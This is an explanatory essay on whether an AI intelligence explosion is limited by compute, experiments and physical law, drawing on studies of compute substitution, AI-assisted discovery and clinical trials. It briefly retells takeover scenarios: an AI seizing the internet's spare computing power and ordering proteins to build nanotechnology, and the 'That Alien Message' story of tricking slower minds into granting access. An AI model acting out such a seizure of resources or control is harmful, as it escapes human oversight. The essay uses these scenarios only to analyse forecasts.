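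To estimate the elasticity, they collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1, which would leave an explosion possible.

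Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford, because a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute as models grow. Suppose the price of a calculation halves while the leading model needs ten times as many calculations to train. A full-sized experiment then costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

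The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. The first estimate is also questionable, because taking the size of the leading models into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right unit.

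### Better and smaller experiments

Believers in an intelligence explosion reply that smarter researchers would need fewer experiments. If 5 in every 100 experiments teach a company something useful, a researcher who ran only useful experiments would learn 20 times as much from the same chips. Better choices couldn't raise the gain above 20 times, because every experiment would already be useful.

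There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when one of its researchers took a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, the result shows improvement between models but not that they have better judgement than people in general.

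Researchers could also run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one. Whitfill and Wu included this ability to extrapolate in their model and found that it affects whether an explosion occurs only if it keeps improving along with the AI. If each doubling of AI efficiency also halved the size of a useful experiment, the number of tests a company could run would grow as fast as its number of AI researchers, and compute would no longer hold them back. But an experiment can shrink only so far before it differs too much from the full-sized version to predict its result.

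An experiment at Anthropic shows the promise of small tests and the problem with them. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But their result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

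Many improvements help more in larger training runs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient for a run of 10^20 calculations and 4 times as efficient for a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only on the small run might discard it. A better researcher might notice that the benefit grew with the size of the run, but would still need to test it at several sizes.

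AI can also help by getting more work out of each chip. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Gains are much harder to find in code that experts have already tuned. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that cut the training time of the company's own language models by 1% in 2025.

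### Cheaper training and larger bills

The evidence suggests that better algorithms have contributed more to AI progress than bigger training runs, so a shortage of chips may not stop it quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses a common scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

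Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and lower is better. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure.

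The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. One reader commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest Claude models may have used more. According to the post, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

That later stage has produced large gains by itself. 机器之心 reports that three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on the same index to o3's 149, so a forecaster who looked only at the size and quality of pretraining would have ranked them in the wrong order.

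Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. A rough calculation shows how small a part of the compute bill a single training run can be. Suppose a modern chip completes 10^15 useful calculations a second. A run of 10^26 calculations then takes 10^11 seconds of chip time. That is about 28 million hours, or 13,000 chips running for three months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the late-November rental price of a B300, an advanced Nvidia chip, as $7.19 an hour. At that price the run costs about $200 million.

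Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. One such run would cost about 2% of that. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year. Serving customers took less than a third, so it does not explain the rest of the July to September spending.

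Dividing past progress into a share for algorithms and a share for compute understates compute's contribution, because researchers found the better algorithms by running experiments that used a great deal of compute. If the supply of chips had stopped growing in 2023, training runs would have stayed small, and researchers would probably have found fewer of those algorithms.

### Algorithms that need larger models

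Past progress in algorithms may also be a poor guide to what AI could do with a fixed number of chips. Many forecasts depend on the return to research, which Davidson defines as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An intelligence explosion requires a return above 1. But companies were increasing their training compute throughout the period these measurements cover. Some algorithms looked better each year only because companies used them in larger models, and those gains would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

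Davidson shows how to correct for this, again with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 calculations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. For a fair comparison, the company should run the new algorithms with 10^25 calculations, as in 2025. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

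He considers this a small correction because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. The correction would be much larger if a company measured an algorithm years after discovering it, when models had grown a thousandfold. But even a small correction matters if the return is close to 1. Suppose the company in Davidson's example had tripled its research effort during the year. Its return would be 1.10 before the correction, which implies an explosion, and 0.83 after it, which implies a gradual slowdown. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the matter, which they could do without new experiments.

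### How long the spending can grow

Anthropic's spending on compute has risen from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion. You estimates that it is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, it would reach $160 billion a year after one year, $2.6 trillion after three, and more than $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, in less than six. The growth has to slow well before then, even if investors remain enthusiastic.

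When growth in compute slows, AI progress will slow too. In Cotra's example, compute supplied 40 of every 100 units of normal progress. If compute stopped growing, those 40 units would disappear, and better algorithms would also become harder to find without more experiments. AI researchers would have to make up for both losses before they could speed up progress.

For now, companies are betting on several more years of growth. Downing reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for chips worth $800 billion, about 20 times its current annual spending on compute. Revenue from Claude covers the cost of serving it, but not the machines on order, so the company depends on investors and future customers. This weakens the forecast that smarter AI will earn enough to cover its own costs. A company can have the best AI researchers and still have to cut their compute if investors decide the returns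 will come too late.

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. Suppose a chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Power then costs 16 cents an hour, about 2% of the $7.19 rental price. Even if electricity prices rose tenfold, running the chip would cost only about 20% more. AI companies can therefore outbid nearly any other user for power that already exists. They can also pay for new power stations, but paying more does little to shorten the years needed to get permits, transformers and transmission lines.

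### Taking compute away from Moonshot

Most leading developers have gained compute, so there are few chances to see what happens when a company loses it. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, may soon provide one. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in foreign data centres by requiring licences. These data centres had let them use Nvidia chips without importing any. Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia but cancelled the deal after the rule was announced, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the rental price and chip speed used above, that money would have bought about three-quarters of a training run of 10^26 calculations.

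People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to become a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, lists the releases so far as July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and reports that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but a person familiar with its operations said the capacity available in China could not make up for the lost foreign compute.

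If Moonshot is right, a shortage of chips would roughly double the time between its models, and its researchers could not make up the difference by thinking harder. That supports the view that compute and labour are poor substitutes. It isn't enough to estimate the elasticity of substitution between them, because nobody has published how much of its compute Moonshot would lose. The delay is also a forecast by company insiders, and a release date is a crude measure of progress, since a model that takes twice as long might also be a bigger improvement.

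Besides losing access to chips, Chinese developers are finding it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. They have relied on this method, but OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it. This has helped to delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters from Moonshot's rival Z.AI. Distillation is a cheap substitute for a company's own experiments, so losing both distillation and chips sets a company back more than losing chips alone.

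Z.AI's response shows that ingenuity can replace some compute. In November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and it says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. There are also illegal ways to get chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the export rules, which is about 750,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each.

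Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that leading AI companies deliberately limit research on new capabilities by shifting most of their compute to customers and safety work. In their example company, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027, a cut of about three-quarters, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

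### Ceilings and delays

A fixed stock of chips does put a ceiling on intelligence, because at some point no better algorithm exists for them to run. Nobody knows how high that ceiling is. Recent growth is no guide, as an equation in Ord's paper shows:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here *K* is the highest level that capability *A* can reach. When *A* is 1% of *K*, growth is 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, a difference too small to measure. When *A* is half of *K*, growth is 50% slower. Developers could therefore be within a few doublings of the limit before they saw any sign of it in their data.

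The human brain's efficiency suggests that the limit on intelligence is not close to human level. A brain runs on 20 watts, so the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China use as much power as 75 million brains. Engineers may never make chips that think as efficiently as brains, but even chips a thousand times less efficient could do the thinking of 75,000 people with the same electricity.

Most of the other limits affect only how fast intelligence grows. A shortage of experiments reduces how much researchers learn each year, and factories and power lines take years to build, which delays the next increase in compute. These delays can still determine whether an intelligence explosion happens. If compute and labour are poor substitutes, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would speed up progress for a while, but then each doubling would take longer than the last until more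 chips arrived, which would happen only as fast as factories and power lines could be built.

Money can remove some of these delays. Within weeks or months, a company can use it to rent chips, attract engineers and outbid other users for electricity. It can also pay for new factories, but those take longer to build, and until they open, one company can get many more chips only if others get fewer. Moonshot had the money for chips in Indonesia but lacked permission to use them.

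## What can be discovered by thought alone and what needs experiments

Extra chips let an AI system think faster, but they do not make cells divide faster or patients recover sooner. The Singularity forecast depends on discoveries in medicine, physics and engineering as well as in AI. A superhuman mind could make them quickly only if it could do without slow experiments or speed them up.

### "Thinkism"

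Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in late 2008 that thought alone was not enough for discovery. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he accepted that people would probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the next day.

Kelly quoted a scenario that illustrates how much believers in the Singularity expected. An AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and then solves protein folding "in a few more hours". Folding is how a protein, which starts as a long chain, takes the shape that lets it work. The AI then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins to specification. Two days later it receives a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device, which can build more advanced nanotechnology.

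Kelly coined the term "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody, however clever, could learn how the human body works by reading all the existing research, because it does not contain enough data. Collecting more takes time because researchers must wait for cells to metabolize, and experiments on living things can last for years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but not to produce instant discoveries.

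### What followed AlphaFold

Part of the scenario has since come true. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and its creators later won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Six years later, nobody has self-building nanotechnology, which in the scenario arrived within two days.

This is only a partial test of the scenario, because AlphaFold predicts shapes and cannot plan a research project. But it shows that protein folding was not the only obstacle. An engineer who knows the shape of a natural protein still doesn't know which new proteins would fit together into a working machine, or whether they would work outside a computer model.

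AlphaFold also needed experiments. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about half a century, which supports Kelly's point about data. But researchers had spent decades building physical models of folding without comparable results, and a better method got much more out of measurements that people already had.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people learn far less from their data than is possible. He made the case in *That Alien Message*, a story from May 2008, a few months before Kelly's essay. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140. One day stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and the pattern turns out to be a message. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. The message is a picture from another universe, and the next one arrives ten years later. From a few such pictures, people work out much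 of the other universe's physics.

The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim. Humanity tricks them into providing internet access, solves their equivalent of protein folding, and has someone mix vials of made-to-order proteins that assemble into nanomachines. The takeover lasts three of the aliens' days. Kelly attacked much the same plan, but Yudkowsky's humans have half a billion years to think during those three days. They also read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories, so even in the story they rely on experiments.

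The story's moral is that Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible theory by "the third frame of a falling apple", though perhaps not as the leading one.

He accepted that a mind can infer only so much from limited data. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty ideal bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones (2^20 is 1,048,576), and forty could pick one from about a trillion. A webcam records millions of bits a second, so the limit sounds very generous.

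However, most of those bits are nearly useless. titotal, a computational physicist, points out that once a viewer has worked out from twenty frames that an apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost no information. Similarly, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than a low-quality one.

The video also lacks the evidence that would favour the right theory. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly moving together. The attraction between two small apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. Choosing Einstein's theory over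 Newton's took still finer measurements, including those of a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

titotal illustrated the argument with one picture of an apple and another of some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so any mind that deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

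Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if it means only that a superintelligence would think of relativity among many possible theories. Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry before Einstein had a use for it. But nobody can build anything with a theory that is only one of millions of candidates. To identify relativity as the most likely, the superintelligence would need measurements that a webcam cannot make.

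### Discoveries hidden in old knowledge

Real AI systems start with far more than three frames of video, as titotal acknowledges. They have most of what scientists have published, which may contain discoveries that nobody has noticed.

In *Think Twice* (2013), the futurist Michael Anissimov argued against Kelly that a genius could have made some inventions much sooner by combining what was already available. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, he wrote, but the first known flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for another 1,400 years.

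CRISPR is a similar case from modern biology. It is part of the immune system of bacteria, and biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but they took about another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit almost any gene.

These examples count against Kelly's strongest claim, that thinking about existing data gets nowhere. But they are all ideas that worked. For each, there may have been many others that looked just as promising and failed, and people had to try them to tell the difference. Such tests can be quick, as with a balloon, but testing a treatment for ageing might take decades.

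Anissimov also cited a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. He concluded that scientific breakthroughs might need less information than people assume. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. A few bits are enough to choose from a list of familiar faces, and the same picture would be of little use to someone who had never seen a picture of him.

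### Faster experiments

Even if experiments are unavoidable, a superintelligence might not have to wait for them as long as people do. Anissimov suggested that it could save time by running each experiment faster, making it smaller, running many at once, and choosing better ones. A physicist could drop a speck of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber thousands of times instead of dropping weights from the Tower of Pisa. A mind with better judgement might need only ten experiments to learn what a lesser one learned from a thousand.

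How much time this saves depends on whether each experiment needs the results of the one before. Suppose a project requires 1,000 experiments that take a week each:

- If a researcher does them one at a time, they take about 19 years.
- If they are independent and there is enough equipment, they take one week.
- If they come in ten rounds, and each round depends on the results of the last, they take ten weeks.

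More robots can shorten the project from 19 years to ten weeks, but no further. Only faster experiments or fewer rounds would shorten it more, and better judgement matters most for reducing the number of rounds.

Laboratories already run many experiments in parallel. Anissimov described a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. In newer automated laboratories, an AI system also decides what to test next. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients over several rounds, and the best reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. Testing one mixture an hour would have taken over four years.

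This was a favourable case for AI. Each reaction finishes within hours, fits in a tiny well and gives a result that a machine can measure. The AI also had to improve a known process, not work out an unknown one. A study of how a drug affects ageing has none of these advantages.

For broader evidence, Anissimov cites the Second World War, when engineers developed or greatly improved radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and computers within six years. He guesses that innovation was three to four times as fast as before the war, although cells, metals and chemicals behaved as they always had. The gain came from money, motivation and large groups of talented people, and an AI with many copies of itself might have all of these. But a speedup of three or four times is closer to Kelly's "significantly accelerated" than to nanotechnology in two days.

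### Simulation

A superintelligence could also replace some experiments with simulations, which run as fast as the available computers allow. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly replied that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body itself. Researchers also have to check a simplified model against the real process, which they can't speed up.

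But a useful simulation doesn't need to model every molecule. Engineers design bridges without tracking the atoms in the steel, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following each movement of the folding chain. Anissimov argued that once experiments have confirmed part of a model, a superintelligence could use that part at computer speed.

Simulation is therefore most useful where people already know what they can safely leave out, as they do with steel beams. But nobody yet knows which of a cell's thousands of interacting chemicals a model of ageing could ignore, and finding out would take the experiments the model was meant to replace.

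### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, took a position between Kelly's and Anissimov's in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would make little difference.

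Amodei borrowed the term "marginal return" from economics, where it means what one more unit of an input adds. When planes are the bottleneck, an air force gets no return from another pilot. He proposed asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? The answer depends on what else the task needs, and he listed five things that could hold it back:

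- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
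- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

All but the last of these may weaken over time. An AI short of data could help design a better microscope, and one slowed by animal tests might get the same information from cells in a dish. Amodei therefore expected intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first but to find more and more ways around the obstacles later.

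He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries came years later than they could have, and many do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

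The repeated successes are weaker evidence than Amodei suggests, because a biologist who makes one famous discovery gets more money, better students and better equipment, which make a second more likely even without exceptional skill. Amodei himself was open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to come one after another and can't all go right the first time.

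### The speed-up formula

Computer scientists have a formula for the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent thinking, and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a project takes two years, half of it thinking and half waiting for experiments, and an AI thinks 1,000 times as fast. Then *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 1,000, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), or 1.998. The thinking now takes about nine hours, but the experiments still take a year.

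| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

The formula for Kelly's argument assumes that experiments take as long as before. Anissimov and Amodei expect a better thinker to need less time for them too. If the AI cuts the time for experiments by a factor *e*, the formula becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*)/*e* + *f*/*s*). In the two-year project, an AI that also cut the experiments to a fifth of the time would raise the speed-up from 2 to almost 10, the rate Amodei forecasts for biology. To reach 100, it would have to cut the experiments from a year to about a week.

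Anyone who forecasts a hundredfold speed-up therefore has to explain what would eliminate nearly all the waiting. Making the AI think a million times as fast instead of a thousand would change almost nothing.

### Yudkowsky's list in 2026

Yudkowsky wrote in a 2007 essay for MIRI that people find it hard to believe that one power could provide a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity. He set no dates, and he was describing a mind more capable than today's AI systems. His list can be used to test both sides because it mixes problems that need no experiments with problems that need a great many.

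| Achievement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician and an AI model proved it in November 2026 |
| Unified theory of physics | Physicists have many candidates and too little data to choose between them |
| Cure for obesity | Drugs can produce large weight loss, but people often regain weight when they stop |
| Cure for cancer | Treatments cure some kinds, and death rates have been falling by about 2% a year |
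| Cure for ageing | Some drugs lengthen the lives of rats, but none has been shown to do so in people |

AI has produced the one item that thought alone could produce, and the others remain unfinished, as Kelly would have predicted. Another possible explanation is that AI systems have so far become better at mathematics than at biology because computers can check a mathematical answer at once, so developers can train AI far more easily on mathematics than on medicine. If so, some of the gap could close without faster experiments.

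### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis sharply limits the error in that estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof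 after four checks:

1. Experts had confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement.
4. Several separate programs, some by outside contributors, checked the logic.

All of this took about a day, because nobody had to measure anything in the physical world. Finding the proof took Alpöge months of work with Claude, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. One number theorist told *Quanta* that the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where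 two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. The proof needed no experiments, but it did need an expert and a large body of earlier human work.

The proof has also given people little new power so far. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the main immediate effect is that results that depended on it are no longer conditional. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The new ideas in the proof can't help much with the rest of mathematics until people or AI systems extract them.

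### Rentosertib

Medicine is slower even when AI does the thinking well. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico chooses its candidate drug, about 18 months after starting the search for a target | Early 2021 |
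| First healthy volunteers take it | Late 2021 |
| A 12-week trial in 71 patients begins | 2023 |
| Researchers publish the results of that trial | June 2025 |
| Insilico starts the Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval | July 2026 |
| The first Phase 3 patient takes the drug | September 2026 |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 or 2030 |

Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the July step. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years (Insilico Medicine, 2026). If approval comes in late 2029, the whole process will have taken about ten years, and the 18 months of discovery will have been 15% of it. With *f* = 0.15, the speed-up formula shows that even instant discovery would have made the process only 1.18 times as fast. Instant thinking alone would have sped it up less,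 because part of those 18 months was spent on laboratory tests.

The human body accounts for only part of the remaining time. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) reports that the Phase 3 trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, and that each will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how much lung capacity they lose over the year. Treatment takes only one of the three to four years before approval. The rest goes on tasks that better organisation could shorten, such as finding patients (an average of only seven per hospital), analysing the results and waiting for regulators.

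A better drug would also be faster to test. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that worked twice as well would need about a quarter as many, or 80 instead of 320. Amodei similarly argues that trials in general are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and points out that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If AI can find drugs with much larger effects, it can shorten trials even if patients' lungs respond no faster.

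Safety testing is harder to speed up, because a drug can work very well and still have a rare side effect. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 patients without seeing a case. Amodei hopes that AI will build models of cells, animals or whole patients accurate enough to replace some of this testing. Regulators would first have to compare the models' predictions with what happened to real patients, including some whose side effects took years to appear.

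## Limits set by physics and mathematics

A Singularity might set aside some rules, but the laws of physics and proved mathematical limits ought to hold for any mind. Better drugs and better organisation could shorten a clinical trial, but no plan, however clever, is likely to get a signal to Mars faster than light.

The physicist Michael Nielsen made this point in a 1998 reply to Vinge, who had called the future beyond the Singularity unknowable. Nielsen thought the forecast combined three separate claims:

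- AI systems will come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- Nobody can predict anything beyond that point.
- Anything the laws of physics allow will become possible, so there is no point in making predictions.

Nielsen considered the first claim highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. Someone who knows what is impossible can rule out some futures without knowing which technologies will exist. Even if every physically possible technology arrived, people would still have to work out what is physically possible, and Nielsen thought they understood this poorly.

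### Nielsen's examples

Nielsen began with Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905. The theory implies that if people could send signals faster than light, they could also send messages into their own past and get a reply before asking the question. Nobody has observed this. Nielsen called faster-than-light communication "very likely" impossible. He was right to hedge, because physical laws depend on evidence and a new experiment could overturn them. But any replacement for relativity would have to agree with more than a century of tests it has passed.

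His next example was copying. A quantum system, such as a single particle of light, can be in a blend of two states, which we can call 0 and 1. In 1982 physicists noticed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose a copier turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11.
2. In quantum mechanics, a device that does this must turn the blend 0 + 1 into 00 + 11.
3. Two real copies of the blend would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1), which is 00 + 01 + 10 + 11.
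4. These are different states, so the copier fails on the blend.

The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can know a law of nature for half a century without noticing what it rules out. A superintelligence might therefore discover new impossibilities as well as make new inventions.

Nielsen's last example, Succinct Circuit Value, comes from computer science. In the ordinary version of the problem, you get a diagram of logic gates, each of which combines 0s and 1s, and you have to find the final output. You can do this by working through the gates in order. In the succinct version, the diagram is too big to write out, so you get a short rule for how the gates connect. A rule that labels each gate with 300 binary digits can describe 2^300 gates, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved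 that in the worst cases the work grows exponentially with the length of the rule, whatever method you use.

Nielsen, a specialist, mistook a conjectured limit for a proved one. He wrote that the proof also covered quantum computers, but it covers only ordinary ones. Experts believed that quantum computers would fail too, but nobody had proved it when he wrote.

### The halting problem

The most famous proved limit in computing concerns a program that could predict whether any other program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program can exist. Suppose somebody has written one and called it H:

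1. Write a new program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to predict what that program will do when it runs on its own text.
2. If H predicts that the program will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that it will run forever, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. Whatever H predicts, D does the opposite.

H is therefore wrong about at least one program. The argument does not depend on who wrote H, so it holds even if a superintelligence did.

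A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. In an intelligence explosion, no AI system could have a general method for checking what every possible successor would do. But it could restrict itself to successors whose behaviour it can prove, as engineers already do with some software. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, points out that people generally know how well-designed programs are supposed to work. Neural networks are much harder to understand, and people can mostly only study their inputs and outputs. This would make it hard for an AI system to be sure how a successor built from them would behave.

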